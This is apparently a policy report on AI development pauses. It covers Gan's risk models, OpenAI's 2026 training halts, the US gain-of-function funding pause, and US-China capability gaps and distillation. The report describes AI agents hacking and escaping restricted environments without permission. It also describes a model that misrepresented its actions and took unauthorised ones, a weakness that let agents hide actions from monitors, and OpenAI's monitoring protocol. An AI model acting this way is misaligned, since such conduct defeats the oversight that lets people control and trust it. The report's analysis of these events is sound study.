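Even if researchers have plenty to study, they may not learn enough in the time available. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how productive safety research would need to be for a slowdown to achieve its aim. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, which lasts 18 months if development continues at full speed. Each month carries some risk of a catastrophe, defined as people irreversibly losing control of AI. The risk rises with capability, and comes both from running a model and from building the next one.

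Safety research reduces this danger according to a simple formula:

danger = (danger without any safety research) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time it grows by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the danger halves. Every month, it grows by

a × 0.086 × y.

Here y depends on the share of a company's compute that safety researchers have. It is 1 at 5% and 2.74 at 100%. The value of a, the researchers' productivity compared with Gan's assumption, is unknown. If a = 1, a month of research on 5% of the compute removes about 8.3% of all later danger.

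Gan then imagines a regulator who makes two promises. The danger will never exceed about 0.049 a month for three companies together, and no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. The calculation goes as follows:

1. With no safety research, just running the final model would carry a danger of 2.82 a month. This is a rate, so it can be greater than one, and it means that a catastrophe would happen after 11 days on average. It is 57 times the limit. Researchers must therefore cut the danger 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
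2. If they have all the compute and are as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 0.69 / (0.086 × 2.74), or about 2.9 months.
3. The whole job takes about 17.2 months.
4. They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. They can therefore be less productive than assumed and still finish, but only down to 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57 of the assumed productivity.

Below 0.57, no schedule allows both promises to be kept. If a rival needed only six months to catch up, researchers would have 24 months and the threshold would rise to about 0.72.

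Even 0.57 is generous, because it assumes no compute goes to building the models. Gan also describes a schedule in which the company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models along the original path a year late. Available compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and safety researchers can have the rest. This schedule works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% in Gan's full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research went back to 5% of compute after the first year, it would have to be 1.08 times as productive as assumed.

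As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured this productivity. Gan finds Amodei's optimism about today's models encouraging but no substitute for a measurement. Gan derives the assumed value from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed several ways to pace AI. The group judged that a system of safety reviews could reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and works backwards to the productivity that would produce the same reduction. The threshold of 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a value that is itself an educated guess. A regulator can use the threshold to decide what to find out before making such promises, but not to determine whether a pause would work.

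The model is more useful for deciding whether to pause early or wait for stronger AI. Gan compares 12-month pauses that start at different times, during which the compute normally used for capability research goes to safety. In the table, month 0 is when AI first automates software engineering, and the risk without a pause is 75%.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts in month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
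|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

If what researchers learn keeps its value, they should pause at the start, even if stronger models would make them three times as productive. Early knowledge protects people from every later model, and delaying the pause means going through part of the dangerous period without that knowledge. A long delay is better only if stronger models make research more productive and early lessons also go out of date. In that case, the delay reduces the risk by about three percentage points.

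So how long safety knowledge stays valid matters as much as how strong the models are, and the evidence on this is mixed. Interpretability methods developed on toy networks failed on real ones, and tests that fooled one generation of models may not fool the next. But Astra left the decoys alone in OpenAI's test even though OpenAI had never trained it on situations built to resemble that test, which suggests that some of what it had learned elsewhere about cheating and unauthorised actions carried over. Month 0 in Gan's model may also lie somewhat in the future, so the table can't show whether a pause today would be better than one next year.

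### Where the compute would go

A halt to capability research would free a lot of chips, and in Gan's model the safety benefit depends heavily on how companies use them. Gan assumes that a company at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. If a pause sent all compute to customers, researchers would learn half as fast as before, mostly from watching models in use. If the capability research chips went to safety research instead, researchers would learn 2.16 times as fast as before. At the assumed productivity, a year of the first kind of pause would remove about 40% of later danger, and a year of the second about 89%.

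Adding compute has diminishing returns because the same researchers can make only so much use of it. In Gan's model, twenty times as much compute makes them only 2.74 times as fast. A real halt might also do worse than either version of the pause, because it could interrupt the safety research, as happened at OpenAI.

A company could also give more compute to safety research without pausing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking this compute from customers, mostly early on, while capability research continues on its original schedule. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it started lower. This reduction is large, but a well-timed pause reduces the risk much further in the same scenario.

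Taking the compute from capability research would also make customers wait longer for new models. Gan finds that customers lose less this way if capability research already uses more than about 64% of compute. One frontier company's 2026 accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. If most of that is capability research, the company could move some of it to safety with relatively little delay.

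Companies and scientists have suggested much larger shares than 5%. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such figures are hard to enforce because cloud providers can distinguish a training run from ordinary use, but would have the same trouble as treaty inspectors in telling safety work from capability work. During a moratorium, inspectors could probably confirm that a company had stopped its largest training runs, but it would be much harder to confirm that the company had moved the idle chips to safety research.

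## What two actual research pauses cost

OpenAI halted part of its frontier training twice in 2026, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some research on dangerous viruses. Both pauses interrupted research already under way, so they give some idea of what a moratorium on advanced AI would lose, though neither was a general moratorium on AI.

### OpenAI's two halts

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, when OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing, it shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It also stopped its frontier models from doing any research job that let them run code or reach the internet. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

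On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It then paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it told the public about the wider halt.

The second halt began after 20 September, when an agent under test reached a public chatbot on the internet without permission. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models, apparently meaning use inside the company, until it had strengthened its systems. The halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

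| Work that stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Late July | Two weeks later |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | 7 August | One job at a time |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Before 1 September | After 1 September |
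| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | About 20 September | 1 October |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the first halt delayed the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, by considerably more than the two weeks most headlines mentioned.

### What the halts cost OpenAI

OpenAI's own account is the main source on the costs of the pauses. The company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to make the pauses look serious but not damaging.

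OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Engineers had to review the suspended jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. They isolated risky jobs from the internet and from one another, removed shared services that an agent might exploit, and cut back standing access rights. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun similar work earlier and moved about 150 product engineers to security from April. Those engineers would otherwise have been building products for customers.

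The only outside estimate in dollars comes from experts who told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the attack. OpenAI was earning about $40 billion a year at the time, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), so even the higher figure is less than four hours' revenue. The estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the value of the delayed research, which were probably much larger.

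OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the compute used for reinforcement learning after 20 July, while teams rebuilt their work within the new restrictions. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

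When OpenAI restricted one model, its researchers mostly found other uses for the chips. The restriction therefore did little harm, but it also did little to slow training overall. To avoid the same result, a moratorium would have to cover every model above some level, and even then people would move chips to whatever work remained legal. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where restricted compute will go.

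Another of its figures suggests that research as a whole continued. In August, the average number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Researchers had more chips and better coding agents than before, which may have hidden a loss. The average also leaves out anyone who couldn't run experiments at all.

The second halt may have done more harm per day because it covered internal use as well as training. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own, and the median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. In September they lost access to the strongest of these agents for 11 days. It is unclear how much this slowed them, since they could presumably use weaker models. A moratorium that stopped only training would not cause this kind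 of slowdown, but one meant to prevent AI from improving itself might.

### What happened to safety work

The July shutdown also affected safety research. To find out whether an agent will misbehave, researchers usually have to let it run code and use tools, which OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from doing. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, but on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs had still not been moved.

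OpenAI did a lot of safety work with the people and chips that could keep working. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new protections. Sam Altman told TIME that the slowdown had also shifted a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. Safety research probably lost some weeks and gained resources afterwards, but OpenAI's figures aren't enough to compare the loss with the gain.

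OpenAI describes the projects behind Astra's better behaviour as long-running. Most of that work must therefore have started before July, so the halt cannot explain all of the improvement.

The halt may have helped keep safety researchers at OpenAI. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more researchers would have left without a pause. He also warned that market pressure would influence how long such efforts lasted. Any voluntary halt has this weakness, because the company losing money during the halt also decides when to end it.

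The first halt did not fix the problem completely. An agent got onto the internet again within about a month of OpenAI announcing its new protections, and Kahn reasonably takes this as a sign that the protections were insufficient. During the second halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming. It also barred frontier training from the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified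 this.

### The lasting cost of monitoring

Monitoring, one of the largest burdens, continued after training resumed. OpenAI now requires automated monitors on all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also requires them whenever Astra uses tools. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

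OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it covers. On a fixed number of chips, that would leave about 83% of the compute for the work. Over a year, the company would lose the equivalent of two months of the monitored work, far more than it lost in either halt.

This results from the safeguards, though, and OpenAI could have introduced them without stopping. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI already had a tool for monitoring its models' reasoning before the July attack but had not switched it on because it underestimated what the models could do. The loss from the halt itself was the work OpenAI could not do while it put the safeguards in place. A company that built them earlier might have needed a shorter halt, or none.

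### Did OpenAI lose ground?

Customers had to wait for Astra, but it's hard to say how long. OpenAI acknowledged delaying parts of the model's development and release, but it had never announced a release date, and Axios noted in August that the timing was unclear even before the pause. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). That was only about two months after GPT-5.6. Work on existing products continued throughout the pause.

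Another delay that month had a different cause. On 28 September OpenAI held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems said in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model misrepresented what it had done and took actions that users had not authorised. OpenAI had planned an October release, and Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI intended to give the model more reinforcement learning for use in later versions, but it probably couldn't start immediately because the second halt was still in force.

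Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. OpenAI held the record on it after its first halt, with GPT-6 Astra's score of 169. It lost the record about two months later, on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. By 17 November Epoch had found that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2.

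The scores can't isolate the effect of the halts, although they may look reassuring to anyone who fears that a short pause is fatal in a race. The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have lost only about one point even if the two halts of 14 and 11 days had stopped all of its progress. A difference that small would be very hard to detect, because a change in training methods or release dates could easily hide it.

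Anthropic is also a poor comparison because it paused too. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan. If both companies lost a similar amount of time, their relative positions would hardly change, however far the pauses set them back. OpenAI was also behind before the pauses. Altman admitted to TIME that the company had fallen short of where it wanted to be on products and pre-training research.

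The halts may also have delayed other models more than the ones released in autumn. The largest run was for later versions of Astra, and a few weeks' delay to it might show up only in a later model, or never, if OpenAI made up the time. Without the halts, OpenAI might have released a stronger model in November or the same one earlier, and no published score can rule that out. The two companies' pauses also provide little evidence about whether a pause lets careless developers take the lead, since both were brief and left others little time to take advantage.

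### The pause in virus research

Virologists faced a much longer halt. The disputed kind of gain-of-function research changes a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Researchers do this to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, or to develop and test vaccines and drugs. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

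On 17 October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the US government stopped new funding for any project that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding, including private funding, to stop such work voluntarily. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless they were likely to make the viruses more dangerous.

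The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, first counted 18 affected projects and later 21. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The NIH eventually exempted 10 of the projects, five on influenza and five on MERS.

Research on MERS shows why exceptions were needed. The virus had killed hundreds of people, mostly in the Middle East, but it doesn't infect ordinary mice, so researchers had no convenient animal for testing vaccines and treatments. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina and others wanted to adapt the virus to mice. That would make the virus more harmful to a mammal, so the wording of the pause covered the work, even though its purpose was to protect people. By December 2014 the NIH had let seven of the first 18 projects go ahead, including the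 five on MERS.

Flu researchers had a similar complaint. Kanta Subbarao, then a virologist at the NIH, argued that the wording could cover routine work on flu vaccines. Manufacturers need strains that grow well in eggs or cells, and a change that helps a virus grow can also change how it behaves in animals. Laboratories that look for drug resistance may have to grow resistant viruses to recognise them.

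Some cases were hard to classify even when nobody claimed an emergency. Baric's group had already begun an experiment that put the surface protein of a bat coronavirus onto a SARS virus adapted to mice. The NIH let the work continue while it considered whether the pause applied, and eventually decided it did not. When the group published its results in 2015, it warned that review panels might judge similar studies too risky to pursue.

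Most evidence about the losses comes from the scientists whose work stopped, who had a stake in the matter. They described interrupted experiments, delayed tools for vaccine research, and young scientists who might avoid the field. Critics such as the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought that safer methods could answer many of the same questions, so giving up the riskiest experiments would sacrifice little. Nobody knows how many vaccines or drugs the pause delayed, or whether it prevented an accident.

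### The rules that followed

The government used the time to work out a policy. It commissioned a large study of risks and benefits, held public meetings, and received recommendations from its biosecurity advisers in May 2016. On 19 December 2017, 38 months after the pause began, the health department adopted a review process and the NIH lifted the pause.

Under the new rules, before the department funded a proposal likely to create an enhanced version of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, a panel of officials from several fields had to review it. The panel asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The rules expressly exempted surveillance and vaccine development, including work on high-growth strains. Flu researchers had asked for this exemption in the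 first weeks of the pause, and it took three years to become policy.

For some researchers, the pause continued past its official end. Kawaoka's H5N1 project, which had stopped in 2014, did not pass the new review until 2018, and its funding resumed in 2019. The review panel examined only a handful of projects in its first years, and critics complained that it worked in secret and that too few projects reached it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for new rules.

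### What carries over to AI

The virus pause is good evidence that broad wording also restricts protective work. Officials defined the banned research by the effects it might have on a virus, and vaccine researchers sometimes need to produce those same effects. A moratorium on AI would face the same difficulty, because alignment methods are often training methods, and testing for dangerous capabilities requires a capable model. OpenAI had this problem in July, even without a law, when it had to shut down safety experiments that used the same systems as everything else.

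Exemptions also took time, even when the case for them was strong. The first virus projects waited up to two months. The same wait would matter more in AI, where the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every four months, by Anthropic's estimate. If development continued elsewhere, a safety team that waited two months for permission would miss half a doubling. The easiest remedy is to write the exemptions before the pause starts. OpenAI could decide for itself which safety jobs to move first, but still needed weeks to build secure places to run them.

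An AI moratorium would also differ from the virus pause in how it was enforced. The US government could stop the virus research largely by withholding money, because it was funding the work. The NIH could identify the affected projects from its own grant records and write to the universities that held the grants. Frontier AI companies pay for their own training with money from investors and customers, so a government would need a law and inspectors to stop it.

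There were also few laboratories, and they needed special containment facilities to work with these viruses safely. AI is somewhat similar, because few companies can train a frontier model today. But many more can train a slightly weaker one, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

The greatest difference is how much a rival could gain. A virologist who stopped for three years risked losing a publication to a competitor in another country, whereas an AI company could lose most of its customers in that time, and its government might fear losing a military advantage. Scientists complained about the virus pause and requested exemptions, but they accepted it. AI companies would have far more reason to fight a halt in court or move the work abroad. OpenAI faced that kind of competition during its halts, but they ended within weeks, before rivals had much time to exploit them.

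## Whether foreign rivals would catch up

OpenAI's halts were too short for a rival to exploit, but a national moratorium could last a year or more. American officials who reject one nearly always give China as the reason. How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on how far behind Chinese developers are now, and on how much of their progress comes from American models that would stop improving.

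### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that since 2023 every model at the top of its capability index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, though the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other measurements mostly fall in that range but disagree about whether the gap is growing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put China's best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, found that the gap was widening. It judged DeepSeek V4 about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months older, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek had said V4 roughly matched much newer American models. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model scored 47. The Tom's Hardware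 article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could reach nine months.

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap at 2.7%. That is a small difference in scores, but a few points on a hard test can take months to gain.

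Epoch counts from the day a model becomes public, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Its December 2026 analysis therefore adds about two months to the lead, which would make it roughly nine months.

These figures all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. During a pause, the important number is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps, and says the second is much harder to estimate because it is a forecast. In a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei treats the two gaps as equal when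 he says that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. That is right only if Chinese developers could keep up their present speed with nobody in front of them.

### What the difference in computing power is worth

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

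These numbers allow a rough calculation of what slowing down would cost. Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so the Americans are four doublings ahead. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, then

lead from compute = 3.25 months × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute).

Halving American companies' research compute would remove one doubling, or about three months. The effect on the actual lead depends on whether distillation closes a fixed share of the gap or a fixed number of months. The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

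| American research compute | Lead from compute alone | Actual lead if distillation closes half the gap | Actual lead if distillation is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now, 16 times China's | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | none |

Under these assumptions, the United States could give up half its research compute and stay ahead. Its lead would not shrink all at once, because it would still have the models it had already trained.

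The value of doubling compute is uncertain, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in November 2025, put a tenfold compute advantage at one to two years, or about four to seven months per doubling. At the upper end, halving the compute advantage once could erase the whole lead.

Nobody knows the compute ratio exactly, because some of China's chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. The predicted lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so it would shrink by only about three months if the true ratio were eight instead of 16.

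A full halt needs a different kind of model, because the formula's logarithm gives an absurd lead of minus infinity when research compute is zero.

### How much Chinese companies learn from American models

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is attractive because it lets a follower skip much of the trial and error that frontier developers go through. Those developers now devote more than half their compute to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model.

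In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with Claude that it blamed on Chinese distillers, and the company MiniMax accounted for about 13 million. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a White House memorandum in April also described deliberate, industrial-scale activity by foreign entities based mainly in China. By September Anthropic's count of suspect exchanges had reached nearly 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

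Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in making distillation look important. But Anthropic gives specific message counts, and OpenAI has made similar accusations against people linked to Moonshot.

The large number of messages in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described doesn't prove that the campaigns had a large effect. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls their impact very mixed, and points out that developers often use another company's model just to clean up data they already have. Chan told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations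 in Chinese papers. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate is close to the Institute for Progress figure, which is based on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's own experiments with distilling its R1 model.

ChinaTalk suspects that the true dependence is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because companies follow in other ways too. It prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another. A follower can wait for prices to fall on the specialised datasets and training tasks that American companies bought at a premium. It also learns which techniques work without having to run the failed experiments, and it may steal secrets or hire people who know them. The spread of a leader's progress to its followers by any of these routes is called diffusion.

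Rivals cannot overtake the leader just by copying it. Epoch AI describes three ways for a company with less compute to keep up: inventing better algorithms and data faster than its rivals, replicating their innovations, and training on their models' outputs. Only the first could put it ahead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader.

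Coding may be the exception. MiniMax's and Alibaba's campaigns both concentrated on it, and ChinaTalk considers it the area where Chinese models are closest to American ones. Good coding models speed up AI research, so a company that had distilled one could use it to make new discoveries after the leader stopped. CNAS reports that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

### Whether the defences work

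American companies have made copying much harder since the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to spot extraction attempts. Anthropic also charges for requests refused as suspected distillation. It says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data, at a possible cost of 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue. At OpenAI, testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

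Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and models that learned from these reconstructions improved greatly. Hiding the reasoning matters less for coding, because a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

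Better safeguards against distillation already seem to have slowed at least one company. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of them.

A new US rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November and may push the release into 2027. Moonshot depends heavily on foreign data centres. If it loses them all, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan told VOA that limits on renting chips affect the big pre-training runs, while defences against distillation matter sooner because they affect the later training that improves an existing model.

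Nearly a quarter of China's compute is rented and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to Institute for Progress figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. By the formula above, losing a quarter of their compute would put Chinese developers only a little over a month further behind. This estimate is far milder than what Moonshot expects, because the formula treats China as a single developer. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips that smaller companies lack. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on Chinese replacements. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

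Successful defences would change the case for a pause. Chinese developers would be further behind when it began, but they would also slow down less during it, because they would already be working mostly on their own.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk used these estimates to ask what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down alone. It considered one policy in which the government limits inputs to development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research, and another in which companies delay releases while they test their models.

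One analysis concludes that limits on inputs such as chips would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less time than one might expect, and its Chinese rivals are already short of chips.

Release delays look even less likely to shrink the American lead. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months of progress by following American models. If American companies hold back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between each side's best models, released or not, might stay the same or even grow. But capabilities would keep growing, so safety researchers would gain little time unless the government combined the two policies.

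On this basis, ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. It attaches caveats to each case and acknowledges that estimates of China's dependence vary considerably. The reasoning about release delays assumes that Chinese companies learn mostly from released models. A delay would not stop theft or employees changing jobs, and distillers could still use models already on sale.

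Epoch and everyone else outside the companies can compare only public models. During a six-month delay, the public American models would stay the same while the Chinese ones improved, so the published gap would shrink even if the real one did not. Politicians who saw it shrink might well end the policy.

### A model of a leader that stops

ChinaTalk's analysis covers slowing down but not stopping. For that, the most detailed treatment comes from the economist who modelled the productivity of safety research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts a leading country and a follower through the same stretch of development, which ends with AI that outperforms top experts. The follower's capability B grows at the rate

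dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (L − B).

The first part is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a, grows at the rate γ as the country gets more chips, and speeds up further (the φ terms) as better AI helps with the work. The second part is diffusion. Each month the follower learns enough from the leader to close a share δ of the gap between its own capability and the leader's (L). Diffusion stops once the follower catches up.

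A simplified example shows why this matters. Say the follower is six steps behind and advances one step a month, the same speed as the leader. Its own research supplies 0.2 of each step and diffusion the other 0.8. Then the leader halts. When the follower has closed half the distance, diffusion supplies only 0.4 of a step a month, so the follower moves at 0.6. With one step to go it moves at about a third of a step a month. With research at a constant speed, the general formula for the catch-up time is

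ln(1 + u) / δ,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Here u is 4 and δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, so catching up takes about 12 months, twice the six-month lead.

Gan's full model also gives 12 months, but that figure is one of its inputs. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are both judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the model works backwards from them to the amount of diffusion that would make them consistent, which is 81% of the follower's initial progress. So anyone who doubts that Chinese companies get four-fifths of their progress from abroad should also doubt that they would need a year to catch up.

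The Institute for Progress estimate gives some reason for doubt. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7%, or about a sixtieth, of the leader's compute. The institute's 16-fold ratio makes China considerably stronger than that. In another of Gan's cases, a follower that starts six months behind with the equivalent of about a fourteenth of the leader's compute catches up in 9.1 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. That is shorter than the original lag because both countries have more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

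A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the main case, this takes only about 0.86% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. With a 16-fold advantage, it takes about 3%. In both cases, the leader could slow down drastically and keep its lead, although a small lead would leave the government little time to respond to a surprise.

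Gan's model also suggests that blocking distillation before a pause would give the leader more time. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the leader's longest feasible pause from 12 months to about 15. The follower then slows down less when the leader stops, but it has so much further to go on its own that it still takes longer to catch up.

### Why slowing down at home could raise the danger everywhere

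A country that stays ahead may still make the world less safe if the follower is more careless and gets closer to dangerous levels of capability while the leader waits. Gan assumes the follower does half as much safety research as the leader does at full speed, and calculates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. The first column below assumes the danger ends when one country reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because it can then stop the other. The second assumes both countries continue until they reach that level.

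| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both continue |
|---|---|---|
| Develops at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and puts the freed compute into safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
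| Slows down whenever monthly risk would pass a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

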